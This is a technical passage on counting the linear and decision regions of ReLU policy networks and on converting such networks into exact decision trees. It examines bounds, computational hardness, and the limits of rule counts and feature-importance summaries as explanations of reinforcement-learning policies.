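These figures fit what Chang and colleagues observed when they converted their trained controllers to trees and compared each tree with the estimated size of one that splits on every unit. Their algorithm removed a larger share of the leaves in networks with more layers. The CartPole trees also grew faster than the MountainCar trees as the networks became larger, which Chang and colleagues attributed to CartPole's extra inputs. The bound guarantees that the algorithm discards at least 36% of the patterns for their CartPole controller with one hidden layer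 of eight units, and at least 59% for the one with two such layers. It discards more if the trained network has fewer regions than the bound allows.

### Typical counts

Networks in practice usually have far fewer regions than these upper bounds. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, study the average over random weights and biases. They take a sufficiently large cube of input space and divide the expected number of activation regions inside it by its volume. For a network with N hidden units in total and n inputs, where N is at least n, the result is at most

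(T × N)^n / n!

Here T is a constant that depends on how steeply the units' pre-activations change with the input and on how tightly the biases cluster. The network's depth doesn't appear in the formula. Hanin and Rolnick also argue, less formally, that the whole input space contains about N^n / n! regions, as it would for a single layer with the same number of units. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units would then have about 128² / 2 = 8,192 regions, compared with the 4.3 million in the table.

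A network with one input shows why the average is so low. Its regions are intervals, and a new one starts wherever some unit's pre-activation crosses zero. For one unit to create many regions, its pre-activation has to cross zero many times. This requires either very steep slopes or precise coordination between the weights of earlier layers and the unit's bias. Random weights rarely produce either, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that both are also hard to learn through training.

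The theorem requires limits on the slopes and on the clustering of the biases, and training is not guaranteed to preserve these limits. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted the regions crossed by two-dimensional slices of the input space as networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. The count started near N² / 2, dipped slightly and recovered over 20 passes through the data.

They also tried to increase the number of regions by training a network to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, which requires a complicated function. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units, so the formula predicts 96² / 2 = 4,608 regions, while the layer-by-layer bound is 148 million. After 2,000 passes through the data, networks that had memorised more points had more regions, but the count never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value. Changing the learning rate or the scale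 of the initial weights didn't alter this.

The theorem doesn't cover networks whose biases are all zero, which have fewer regions. Stable-Baselines3 initialises PPO policy networks with zero biases. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units, all 64 lines then pass through the origin and make at most 128 regions. The network can approach the maximum of 2,081 regions only after training has moved the lines so that they no longer all meet at one point.

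### Regions along the path of a policy

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) examined policy networks directly in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO on four simulated movement tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer. They used 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, and trained each five times for two million steps. Because the actions are continuous, there are no decision regions to count, so the study concerns linear regions, identified by activation patterns.

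HalfCheetah's 17 inputs make it infeasible to count the regions in the whole input space, so Cohan and colleagues counted how many times the agent's path crosses from one region into another. They joined successive states with straight lines and calculated every crossing exactly. The count includes regions that the agent jumps over between two time steps, so it can exceed the number of regions in which the agent chooses an action. It also includes repeat visits, which are common because a running gait is repetitive. To compare networks, they divided the number of crossings by the length of the path and the number of hidden units.

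They used two kinds of trajectory. A fixed trajectory comes from the finished policy, and they examined the same trajectory in earlier versions of the network to see how the regions along it had changed. A current trajectory comes from whichever version of the policy they were examining.

Along fixed trajectories in HalfCheetah, the number of region crossings rose by about 50% during training. Along trajectories from the current policy, crossings started near zero and rose quickly as the agent learned to move. But these trajectories also grew longer, so the density of crossings fell. By the end, the density was in the same range as along paths produced by random actions, so training had not made the regions especially small around the states the agent visits.

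The density per hidden unit agreed to within about 30% across network shapes, although deeper networks had somewhat denser regions. The number of crossings on a path of a given length is therefore roughly proportional to the number of units. A network with 192 units has about six times as many crossings as one with 32, even though both are large enough to learn the task.

The training method also affects the count. Cohan and colleagues trained additional HalfCheetah networks to imitate the finished policies. These networks had the same shapes as the originals and reached similar returns, but they crossed far fewer regions, and their density didn't rise during training. The cause is uncertain because they also started from different initial weights. With SAC, the density was very different from PPO's at first but later changed in much the same way. Density along the fixed trajectory also rose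 gradually in a spacecraft-landing task, which has no repeating gait.

The count can be much smaller when the input domain is restricted, as with the power-grid controller that Logemann and Veith examined, which had two linear regions.

### Why large networks are hard to count

Stargalla and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm for counting the regions of a large network is very unlikely to exist in general. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Their results use two standard classes of difficult problem. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as difficult as counting all the solutions to any such problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for either class.

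The table gives the results for convex, connected and affine regions, which depend only on the function that the network computes.

| Task | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether there is more than one region | polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Count the regions exactly | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Approximate the count | unknown | NP-hard | NP-hard |

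Deciding whether a network has more than one activation region is trivial, but counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer.

To decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region, the algorithm looks for creases in the output. Each unit creates a crease along its hyperplane, and only units that share a hyperplane can cancel each other's creases. The algorithm groups units by hyperplane, multiplies each unit's output weight by the steepness of its pre-activation, and adds up the results in each group. If every total is zero, the creases cancel and the output has a single formula. In the enlarged MountainCar network, the two surplus units share the line position = −0.5. Their pre-activations are equally steep and their output weights are +1 and −1, so their total is zero.

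With two hidden layers, the crease test no longer works, because a second-layer unit can bend the output in places that depend on many first-layer units at once. Stargalla and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard. Given a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, they build a network with n inputs whose output is zero everywhere if no combination of values makes the formula true. If some combination does, the output rises above zero in a small area around the corresponding point. Deciding whether the network has more than one linear region therefore also decides whether the formula can be true, a classic NP-hard problem. Deciding whether a network has more than K regions is also NP-hard, for any fixed K.

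The same construction applies to decision regions. Suppose that an agent takes action A when this network's output is positive and action B otherwise. The policy has a second decision region only if the formula can be true, so it is NP-hard to tell whether the agent would ever take action A. This is hard even with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues cite a proof by Froese, Grillo and Skutella that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with answers that are easy to check) to decide whether a one-layer network without biases ever has a positive output. It is easy, however, to decide whether such a network has more than one linear region.

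Approximating the number of regions is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues build networks with n inputs and three hidden layers that have one region if a logical formula can't be true and at least 2^n + 1 if it can. With 17 inputs, that means either one region or at least 131,073. Even a very rough estimate would distinguish the two cases, so guaranteeing such an estimate is NP-hard. They prove a slightly weaker result for two hidden layers. Randomised estimates with guaranteed accuracy face a similar obstacle.

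These results concern the hardest networks of each size, and the difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs. When the number of inputs and layers is small and fixed, the number of regions is polynomial in the width, and an algorithm can list them all. This is why exact conversion is practical for small MountainCar and CartPole networks. Regions may also be easier to count in trained networks than in the ones used in the proofs, since trained networks tend to have fewer. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that exploit this. But some of their hard cases also have relatively few regions, so having few regions doesn't guarantee that they are easy to count.

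Anyone who reports a count for a large network should therefore state the definition, input domain and counting method they used. Complete enumeration gives an exact number, but it is usually feasible only with few inputs or within a small box. The number of distinct activation patterns in a sample of observations is a lower bound on the number of activation regions, and the binomial formula gives an upper bound. These bounds can be many orders of magnitude apart. If a policy network with 17 inputs and 64 hidden units in one layer produces 5,000 patterns in a million observations, it has at least 5,000 activation regions and at most about 2.1 × 10^15.

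## What a small rule count does and does not show

According to the rule-counting argument, a short list of rules shows that a network's surplus units add nothing. The argument depends mostly on its third step, that surplus units would have produced more rules if they affected the behaviour. A simple test is to add units to a network whose policy we already know and see whether the rule count changes.

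### Padding the one-unit network

The one-unit MountainCar network pushes right when the velocity v exceeds 0.001 and left otherwise. Suppose we add two hidden units, this time both computing max(0, p − 1), where p is the position, and connect them to the score for right with weights +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so the policy stays the same.

The conversion algorithm of Chang and colleagues still splits on these units, even though they never affect the action. The tree first tests whether v is positive. In both branches it then tests whether p exceeds 1, which determines the state of both new units. Where v is positive, it also compares the scores for left and right. The resulting tree has six leaves, one for each cell of the table, compared with three in the original tree.

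| Velocity | p ≤ 1 | p > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 0 | left | left |
| 0 < v ≤ 0.001 | left | left |
| v > 0.001 | right | right |

Two leaves would be enough, one for v > 0.001 and one for everything else. The same policy could also produce a much larger tree. A hundred cancelling pairs, each with its own position threshold, would give 303 leaves. If the pairs switched along sloping lines instead, there could be 5,152 activation regions and at least as many leaves.

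The raw count therefore depends on the weights. The smallest count is the fewest leaves in any tree that matches the policy on a stated domain, and it depends only on the actions the policy chooses there and the kinds of test the trees may use. If two networks choose the same action everywhere in the domain, any tree that matches one also matches the other, so the smallest tree has the same size for both as long as the same kinds of test are allowed.

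The domain affects both counts. Positions in MountainCar stop at 0.6, so p − 1 is never positive. If the conversion accounts for the observation limits, the branches with p > 1 are empty and the padded network has three leaves again. On the states where episodes start, which all have zero velocity, the single rule "push left" is enough.

The order of the units also changes the tree. If the two new units came first in the hidden layer, the tree would still have six leaves, but its root would test p > 1. A reader who assumed the root test mattered most would conclude that the policy depends mainly on position, which the policy ignores. Swapping hidden units or rescaling neighbouring layers together leaves a network's function unchanged. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) uses this freedom to store networks in less space, searching among equivalent versions for one that compresses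 well. When the method also allowed small changes to the function, it reduced the compressed size of SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, by up to 23.4%.

### Forms of surplus capacity

Surplus units can take several forms, and most of them add no leaves. The examples below apply to MountainCar within its observation limits.

| Form | Example | Effect on the exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| Dead: off on every input | max(0, p − 1) | none |
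| Always on, when other units already supply the same weighted sum | max(0, p + v + 2), alongside max(0, p + 2) and max(0, v + 1) | no test; its formula merges into later ones |
| Duplicate | a second copy of max(0, v) | no extra test, because the test for the first copy settles both |
| Cancelling | two copies of max(0, p + 0.5) with output weights +1 and −1 | a test with the same actions on both sides |
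| Equal shift | max(0, p), added to all three scores | a test with the same actions on both sides |

A network with 500 dead, always-on or duplicate units can therefore have the same three-leaf tree as the one-unit network. A small raw count shows that the units divide the domain into few regions, but not how many units the network has or needs.

The first step of the argument, that the network has more units than its behaviour needs, therefore requires separate evidence. One way to get it is exact compression, which looks for a smaller network with the same outputs. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls two networks equivalent if their outputs agree on every input, and locally equivalent if they agree on every input in a given domain. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) applies exact compression to classifiers with five layers of 100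 units and with two layers of 800, while earlier work stopped at two layers of 100. Many policy networks are no larger than these classifiers.

Exact compression can still leave some surplus units in a policy network, because it preserves the scores, while the policy depends only on which score is highest. For example, it would have to keep the equal-shift unit in the table, which changes all three scores on a third of the track but never changes the action.

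Some kinds of surplus are also fragile. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) studies networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and cites a 1992 theorem by Sussmann. For almost all weight settings, two such networks compute the same function only if swapping hidden units or flipping their signs turns one into the other. A network with a surplus unit is an exception, because that unit can be replaced with any unit whose output weight is zero, which gives infinitely many equivalent networks that are not related by swaps or flips. Exactly compressible tanh networks are therefore so rare that training from random weights would almost never produce one.

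Dead ReLUs are much more robust than surplus tanh units. In MountainCar, the unit max(0, p − 1) stays dead if training moves its threshold from 1 to 0.9 or 1.2. Cancelling ReLUs are as fragile as surplus tanh units. If two copies of max(0, p + 0.5) feed the score for left with weights +1 and −0.99 instead of +1 and −1, the decision boundary stays at v = 0.001 up to position −0.5, then rises gradually to v = 0.012 at position 0.6. Because of this bend, the smallest exact tree needs three leaves instead of two, although the action changes in only 2.4% of the observation space.

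A trained network may contain many near-cancellations like this one, and each can add leaves that no exact simplification can remove. A high count, even after merging, is therefore weak evidence that a policy is complex. Two rules may describe almost all of the behaviour while the exact tree needs hundreds of leaves for the rest.

### Different policies with the same count

An added unit can also change the policy without adding any rules. For example, we could add a unit that computes max(0, p + 2) to the original one-unit network and connect it to the score for left with weight 0.01. The unit is always on within MountainCar's limits, so it adds no test. The exact tree still has three leaves and still simplifies to two.

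But the decision boundary has moved from v = 0.001 to v = 0.021 + 0.01p. At position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the car now pushes right only if its velocity exceeds 0.016. The old and new policies choose different actions in about 12% of the observation space. The third step of the argument is false because the extra unit changed the policy without increasing the number of extracted rules.

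Policies with the same rule count can have even less in common. "Push right if v > 0.001, otherwise left" and "push right if p > 0.5, otherwise left" both have two rules, but they disagree on about 49% of the observation space. In a standard episode, the second policy always pushes left, so the car never reaches the flag. Even policies with the same rule count and the same boundary can differ, because swapping "left" and "right" in the first policy reverses every action without changing either.

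If the tree is exact, a small rule count proves that the policy's behaviour has a short description on the stated domain, however large the network is. There are reasons to expect this fairly often. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of the function a model has learned. In an experiment with handwritten digits, complexity depended strongly on how the weights were initialised, and over-parameterised networks that started from random weights were less complex. The paper suggests that high-capacity models can adapt to data without becoming more complex than necessary.

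### A power-grid controller with two linear regions

Rule counting looks attractive in cases like Logemann and Veith's power-grid controller, whose exact tree has only two leaves. The controller reads the voltage at ten buses, the points where lines, loads and generators connect, and sets how much active and reactive power a solar inverter feeds into the grid. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and helps to regulate the voltage. The aim is to keep every voltage close to its nominal value of 1 per unit.

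In the region that contains almost all the simulated observations, the two outputs weight the voltages as follows:

| Bus | Weight for active power | Weight for reactive power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.006 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.009 | −0.010 |
| 5 | −0.005 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.001 | −0.010 |
| 7 | −0.004 | −0.001 |
| 8 | −0.006 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.013 | −0.006 |
| 10 | 0.003 | −0.013 |
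| 11 | −0.004 | 0.018 |

Logemann and Veith point out that the largest weight for reactive power is on bus 5, where the inverter is. They compare this to a simple standard controller that measures the voltage only at its own bus, and conclude that the agent has learned to identify that bus. They also note that bus 2 has a high weight, and that it is close to the transformer and strongly influences the other voltages.

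This interpretation is less secure than the formula itself. Bus 5 leads buses 2 and 11 by only 0.001, the smallest difference the published figures can show. The voltages also rise and fall together, as Logemann and Veith observe, so training did little to favour one bus over another. Moving some weight from bus 5 to bus 4 would barely change the controller's output on the simulated data, but it would change the interpretation of what the agent had learned. The paper also places the inverter on bus 5 in the text but labels it "Bus 4" in the plot of its settings. This may be a numbering slip, but if the label is correct, the inverter's bus has a weight of −0.010.

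When all the voltages rise together, the response depends on the sum of the weights, which is 0.030 for reactive power and 0.003 for active power. A rise of 0.01 per unit at every bus changes the network's outputs by only 0.0003 and 0.00003, respectively. In the plotted run, the reactive setting stays between about 0.735 and 0.743 megavars, and the active setting between about 1.8685 and 1.8688 megawatts. A single rule with two constant settings would come within about 1% of the controller throughout that run. The rule count is therefore small partly because the controller hardly responds to its inputs.

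The example can't support the first step of the rule-counting argument either, because the paper doesn't give the size of the network, and a network of almost any size could have two regions. Inside the box of observed voltages, one flat surface separates the regions. Units that don't switch inside the box are dead or always on there, and the network could have ten or ten thousand of them.

Restricting the inputs to the observed range also helps keep the count low. In the plotted run, the voltages stay between about 1.03 and 1.11, which is a fifth of the permitted band of 0.8 to 1.2. With ten buses, a box with the plotted range on every axis covers (1/5)^10, or about one ten-millionth, of the permitted volume. The number of regions in the rest of that volume is unknown, and it matters most when something goes wrong. In a simulation without the controller, the voltages left the permitted band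 and the grid disconnected the affected buses, whose voltages then dropped to zero.

Logemann and Veith also converted a controller for MountainCar with continuous actions, this time over the whole observation space. The car's path in one episode passed through at least four regions, even though the controller has only two inputs.

The number of regions also does not show how much the controller's behaviour changes between them. Logemann and Veith therefore compare the formulas in neighbouring regions by calculating 1 − |cos α|, where α is the angle between their lists of weights and constants. A large value suggests an abrupt change. But because the measure uses the absolute value, it is zero when one region's formula is v and its neighbour's is −v, even though the two formulas push the car in opposite directions.

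### Short fitted explanations

The length of a fitted explanation is not evidence about the network if its author chose that length in advance. For example, the single rule "push right" can be fitted to any MountainCar network, though it is usually a poor explanation.

A fitted tree can also differ from the network in what it relies on. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a PPO-trained agent that manages a grid by switching which elements connect to which bus. The study trained a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees, to imitate the agent. It then compared how important each input was across all three models.

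The agent relied most on the load on line 11, while both imitators relied most on the bus that element 8 was connected to. Overall, the agent relied mainly on line loads and the imitators mainly on connections. By the tree's own measure of importance, 14 of its top 20 inputs described connections and two described line loads. The paper suggests that operators may find such a tree easier to audit, since they think about switching in terms of connections. It also warns that the tree's rules may fail if the same connections occur under different electrical conditions.

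### Boundaries and rules across widths and training runs

If surplus units added nothing, we might expect networks of different widths, or the same network trained twice, to have similar decision boundaries. In 2022, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues tested this in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took three training images at a time, drew the plane through them in the space of possible images, and had the networks classify 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks put in the same class, averaged over 500 planes.

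With standard SGD training, the score between separate runs of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, was 83.74%. Two such networks therefore disagreed at about 16% of points, although each classifies about 95% of test images correctly. The score for a vision transformer was 75.13%. A different training method raised the ResNet-18 score to 87.22%. Wider convolutional networks tended to be more reproducible, and the widest in the study had the highest score.

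Somepalli and colleagues then varied the width of ResNet-18 and counted the connected decision regions on each plane. For some of these networks, they deliberately mislabelled 20% of the training images. The count peaked at the width where the network was just large enough to fit nearly all its training data, and reproducibility dropped there. Much narrower and much wider networks had fewer regions and were more reproducible. With correct labels, the peak was smaller and came at a slightly lower width.

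These results support part of the rule-counting argument by showing that a wider network can have fewer decision regions. But they also show that we can't tell from a low count whether a network has too few units or many more than it needs. The count also depends on which inputs are chosen, as it did for the grid controller. On planes through scrambled images, the regions were large and uniform, so a count there would have missed nearly all the structure found near real photographs.

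Later work often compares predictions directly instead of counting regions. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines the variability of a boundary as the probability that two separately trained networks classify a random input differently. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) calls the same kind of quantity "churn". Using about 500,000 trained networks, it found evidence of a limit to how well one can predict which weights training will reach, because starting points with different outcomes can be extremely close together.

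Reinforcement learning agents collect their own training data, so two training runs can diverge further than they would for classifiers trained on the same photographs. Liu trained eight agents on CartPole and eight on Acrobot, in which the agent has to swing up a two-link arm. Each agent had two hidden layers of 64 units, and within each task the agents differed only in their random seed.

To make the agents' rules comparable, Liu divided the range of each input into four bins, giving 256 possible cells for CartPole and 4,096 for Acrobot. A rule pairs a cell with an action. Liu kept a rule if the training log contained at least eight examples of it and the agent had taken that action in at least 70% of its visits to the cell. The overlap between two agents is the number of rules they share divided by the number of distinct rules they have between them.

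| | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules per agent | 100 to 145 | 77 to 303 |
| Average overlap between two agents | 0.557 | 0.096 |
| Cells with a rule from all eight agents | 38 | 2 |
| Of these, cells where all eight agree on the action | 38 | 0 |
| Cells with rules from both seed 11 and seed 29 | 77 | 98 |
| Of these, cells where their actions conflict | 0 | 77 |

On CartPole, the agents with seeds 11 and 29 had an overlap of 0.58 and no conflicts in 77 shared cells. Liu compared their actions in 10,000 new states, half from each agent's own episodes. They chose the same action in only 51.38% of the states (95% interval 50.48% to 52.26%). CartPole has only two actions, so this is close to chance. Guessing each agent's more common action in its own states would have been right 51.32% of the time.

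The disagreement has a simple pattern. Each agent pushed left and right about equally often in states from its own episodes, but almost always pushed in one direction in states from the other agent's episodes. In the 5,000 states from seed 29's episodes, seed 11 pushed left 4,994 times. In the states from seed 11's episodes, seed 29 pushed right every time.

Agents that behave differently may still have matching rules because the cells are coarse. A rule gives the usual action for a whole cell, so two agents can share a rule while disagreeing about many of the states inside it. With a 70% threshold, they could choose the same action in as few as 40% of those states. The rules also summarise actions sampled throughout training, so they partly describe earlier versions of the agents. Exact trees of the finished networks would avoid both problems.

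The result comes from a single pair of agents. In Liu's tests, seed 11 reached the maximum return of 500, while seed 29 averaged 131, the worst of the eight. Some disagreement between them is therefore unsurprising, and the study doesn't establish how often two equally successful agents would differ this much. Still, one pair is enough to refute the claim that agents with similar rules must behave similarly. On Acrobot, all eight agents received the minimum return of −500 when they took their highest-scoring actions, yet their rule counts differed by a factor of almost four.

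## Making an exact tree readable

Choosing the same action as the network on every input is not enough to explain a policy. A copy of the network does this as well as an exact tree and is much easier to make, yet nobody would call it an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states formally that any circuit, meaning a part of a network that performs a task, is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself. The paper calls this the trivial interpretation and says it is "not very useful".

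Monke and colleagues accept much of this objection, and their largest example, a network that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land from 54 measurements, shows why. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and seven outputs, and a network of this shape has 5,831 weights and constants. The tree has 7,638,684 nodes, even though RENTT built only the branches that the data reached. Following a single decision through the tree is hardly any easier than following it through the network. With one test for each hidden unit, a path takes 96 × 54 = 5,184 multiplications, plus 378 for the seven scores at the leaf, for a total of 5,562, compared with 5,728 in the network.

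Proponents of exact trees argue that the tree sorts the information in the network's weights by input, into reachable regions with one formula each. A reader can then look up facts that are hard to see in the raw weights, such as how far an observation is from the nearest surface where the formula changes. There are too many of these facts to read one by one, so the case for exact trees depends on how well people can summarise them. Every summary leaves something out, and the proof that the tree equals the network doesn't automatically extend to the summary.

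### Feature importance

For region m, let wₘ(a, j) be the effective weight of input j in the score for action a. Monke and colleagues call this weight the input's effect. The input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, which they calculate at three levels:

- Local: wₘ(a, j) × xⱼ, for one observation x in region m.
- Regional: the average size of the local contributions, ignoring their signs, over the observations in region m.
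- Global: the average of the regional contributions over all regions.

They report separately whether the average contribution is positive or negative.

In the local version, the contributions and the effective constant add up exactly to each score. But a policy's action depends on the differences between scores. Suppose the one-unit MountainCar network adds max(0, p) to all three scores, where p is the position. At position 0.4 and velocity 0.05, position contributes 0.4 to every score and velocity contributes 0.05 to the score for right. Position looks eight times as important as velocity, although position doesn't affect the action. Applying the formula to the difference between two scores solves this, because the position terms cancel.

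An input's contribution also depends on where zero falls on its scale. Monke and colleagues rescale all inputs to run from 0 to 1. If we rescale velocity this way, its contribution to the score for right rises from 0.05 to 0.12, and the constant falls from 0 to −0.07. Velocity's contribution more than doubles, although the score stays the same.

The global version loses more information. It gives a region with one observation the same weight as a region with a million. Averaging can also cancel out an input's effects. For example, the function |x| has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it, so with one region on each side, the global effect of x is zero even though x is the only input. The global contribution avoids this by ignoring signs, so it can't show that an input raises the output in some regions and lowers it in others.

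### Comparison with other importance methods

Monke and colleagues compared their values with those from five established methods that need only a model's outputs. LIME fits a simple model around one observation. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, an idea from game theory. BreakDown fixes the inputs one after another and records how the average prediction changes. Shapley Effects (SE) and SAGE give each input a single figure for a whole data set.

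The first tests used functions with known answers. On a network trained to compute |x|, RENTT recovered the slopes of −1 and 1. SHAP and BreakDown agreed with RENTT after correcting for their different baseline, the average output of 0.5. LIME's values formed plateaus or an S-shaped curve, depending on its settings.

Another network learned a linear function with a weight of 4 on the first input and 1 on the second. RENTT gave them contributions of 0.39 and 0.1, close to the expected ratio of four to one. SE gave 0.057 and 0.0034, a ratio of about 17, and SAGE gave 0.054 and 0.0027, a ratio of 20. Monke and colleagues conclude that SE and SAGE misrepresent how the inputs compare, but these methods may just measure something different. SE divides up the variance of the output, which grows with the square of the weight, so the two inputs should differ by a factor of 16 if they have the same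 spread. SAGE measures how much each input improves predictions, which also grows with the square of the weight if it uses squared error. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison can favour one of them.

The methods diverged further on more complex data. SE ranked the inputs much as RENTT did on five of eight data sets, including the linear function. The two rankings were almost unrelated on a car-evaluation data set and tended to be opposed on the forest data. For individual classifications, RENTT's values differed from those of LIME, SHAP and BreakDown by about 1,700% to 10,400%. Part of this gap may come from a difference in units, because RENTT's formula describes the scores before the final softmax or sigmoid, whereas the other methods would normally explain the resulting probabilities.

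Monke and colleagues also ran each established method on both the network and its tree. A method that uses only a model's outputs should give the same explanation for two models whose outputs are identical. On regression tasks, BreakDown's two explanations typically differed by less than 5%, but on three of the classification tasks they differed by more than 200%. Monke and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the methods, but differences this large suggest that the network and the tree gave different outputs for some of the inputs the methods used. These methods create artificial inputs by mixing values from different observations, and RENTT's tree may have no branch for such an input.

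Once the tree exists, feature importance is quick to compute. Local explanations took 0.02 to 0.04 seconds, which was 300 to 500 times faster than LIME and 1,800 to 7,500 times faster than SHAP. Most of the computation goes into the conversion, which is limited mainly by memory. Memory use grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power of 1.7 to 1.9, compared with a power of about 8.6 for EC-DT. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and require 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

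These estimates come from data sets with 150, 768 and 1,728 observations. RENTT builds at most one path per observation, so a small data set limits the size of the tree even when the network is large. A policy's training log can contain millions of observations, so its tree could be correspondingly larger.

### Boxes and neighbourhood graphs

Feature importance summarises the formulas, but a reader also needs to know the region where each formula applies. These regions have slanted sides, which are hard to picture with more than three inputs. Logemann and Veith replace each region with the largest box that fits inside it, so the rule becomes a separate interval for each input.

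If the region is the set of inputs that satisfy Ax ≤ b, and the box stretches from corner x to corner x + y, the task is to

maximise Σⱼ ln yⱼ subject to Ax + A⁺y ≤ b,

where A⁺ is A with its negative entries set to zero. Each inequality is hardest to satisfy at one particular corner of the box, where the inputs with positive coefficients are at their upper ends and the others at their lower ends. The constraint checks that corner, and if the corner satisfies the inequality, so does the rest of the box. Maximising the sum of the logarithms maximises the volume.

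In their illustration, the region satisfies |x − 3y| ≤ 10 and |2x + y| ≤ 10, where x and y are now the two inputs. The largest box runs from −4 to 4 in x and from −2 to 2 in y, so its area is 32. Logemann and Veith give the region's area as 53.88 and conclude that the box covers 59.4% of it. But the inequalities give an area of 400/7, or about 57.1, so the correct share is 56%.

The share of a region that its largest box covers can fall quickly as inputs are added. For example, if the region contains all points whose d inputs are at least zero and sum to at most 1, the largest box has sides of length 1/d and covers d!/dᵈ of the region. That is 50% with two inputs, 9.4% with four and 0.04% with ten, the number of voltages that the power-grid controller reads.

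Every input inside a box follows the region's formula, so the summary contains no false statements. But the inputs it omits lie along the slanted sides, and an oblique decision boundary is one of those sides. The boxes therefore cover the inputs closest to the boundary least well. Logemann and Veith consider filling the gaps with more boxes but point out that this makes the overview more complicated, which is the same staircase problem.

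*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (2026) instead converts the weights of each region's linear formula into trees of logical conditions. The method needs the network's output for all 2ⁿ combinations of n input attributes. With 17 attributes there are 131,072 combinations, so the method suits only small problems.

Logemann and Veith also draw a neighbourhood graph, in which each region is a dot and a line joins two regions that touch. Dot size shows the region's volume, and line thickness shows how much the formula changes between the two regions. They can add the agent's path to the same graph. In MountainCarContinuous, the action is a force instead of a choice between three pushes. The path there starts in one region, crosses a second and then a third with a steep formula, and ends in a large region where the car reaches the flag.

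The graph works with any number of inputs, but it leaves out most of the geometry. Two regions count as neighbours even if they meet only at a single point, so when two lines cross, all four regions around the crossing are neighbours of one another, including the diagonally opposite pairs. The measure of change ignores scale as well as sign, so it is zero between the formulas v and 100v, although the second responds a hundred times as strongly.

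A thick line can also be misleading. Logemann and Veith use it to look for sudden changes in control, but a ReLU network's output can't jump. Where two regions meet, their formulas give the same value, and only the slope changes. Jumps occur when a policy converts scores into discrete actions, and a graph of linear regions doesn't show where that happens.

The graph also has a dot for every region, so it is no shorter than the tree. A network with two inputs and one layer of 64 hidden units can have up to 2,081 regions, and checking which of them touch would mean checking about 2.2 million pairs.

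### Simplifying a converted policy by hand

A person can also shorten the tree by judging which terms matter. Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a MountainCarContinuous policy with one hidden unit and converted it into this tree, where p is the position and v the velocity:

- If −2.2 − 3.8p + 114.3v ≤ 0, output −6.1.
- Otherwise, output −102.3 − 169.8p + 5116.5v.

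The force has to lie between −1 and 1, so −6.1 means a full push to the left. Orfanos reasoned that the velocity terms dominate and simplified the policy to "push fully left if v ≤ 0, otherwise push fully right". The average reward fell only from 92.8 to 92.2, and 90 counts as solving the task.

Velocity has the largest coefficients, but the velocities are small. At v = 0.01, the velocity term in the first test is about 1.1, which is less than the constant of 2.2. The original policy's force changes direction along the line v ≈ 0.020 + 0.033p, while the simplified policy's changes at v = 0. The two policies push in opposite directions between these lines, a region covering about 12% of the observation space. For example, at position 0 and velocity 0.01, the original pushes fully left and the simplified policy pushes fully right.

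This disagreement barely changes the reward because of how the task calculates it. An episode earns 100 for reaching the flag and loses 0.1 times the square of the force at every step. At full force, a reward of 92.8 corresponds to about 72 steps and 92.2 to about 78. The two averages therefore show that both cars reach the flag and that one takes slightly longer. They also come from different episodes, in which each policy visits its own states, so they don't compare the two policies' actions in the same state. The small loss in reward is good evidence that the short policy is a competent controller, but not that the decision boundary stayed the same.

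Orfanos also simplified a tree for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, by retraining two of its tests to use fewer inputs. One now checks only whether either leg is touching the ground. The average return fell from 249.1 to 246.8, but this too compares returns, not actions.

### Measuring readability without human subjects

Studies with human readers could test whether a simplified tree is easier to read, but they are expensive. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2025) instead uses two proxies for simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a policy by hand. The time a computer takes to choose one action is a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

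To make the measurements comparable, they "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, without loops or array operations. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same whatever their size, which contradicts earlier user studies.

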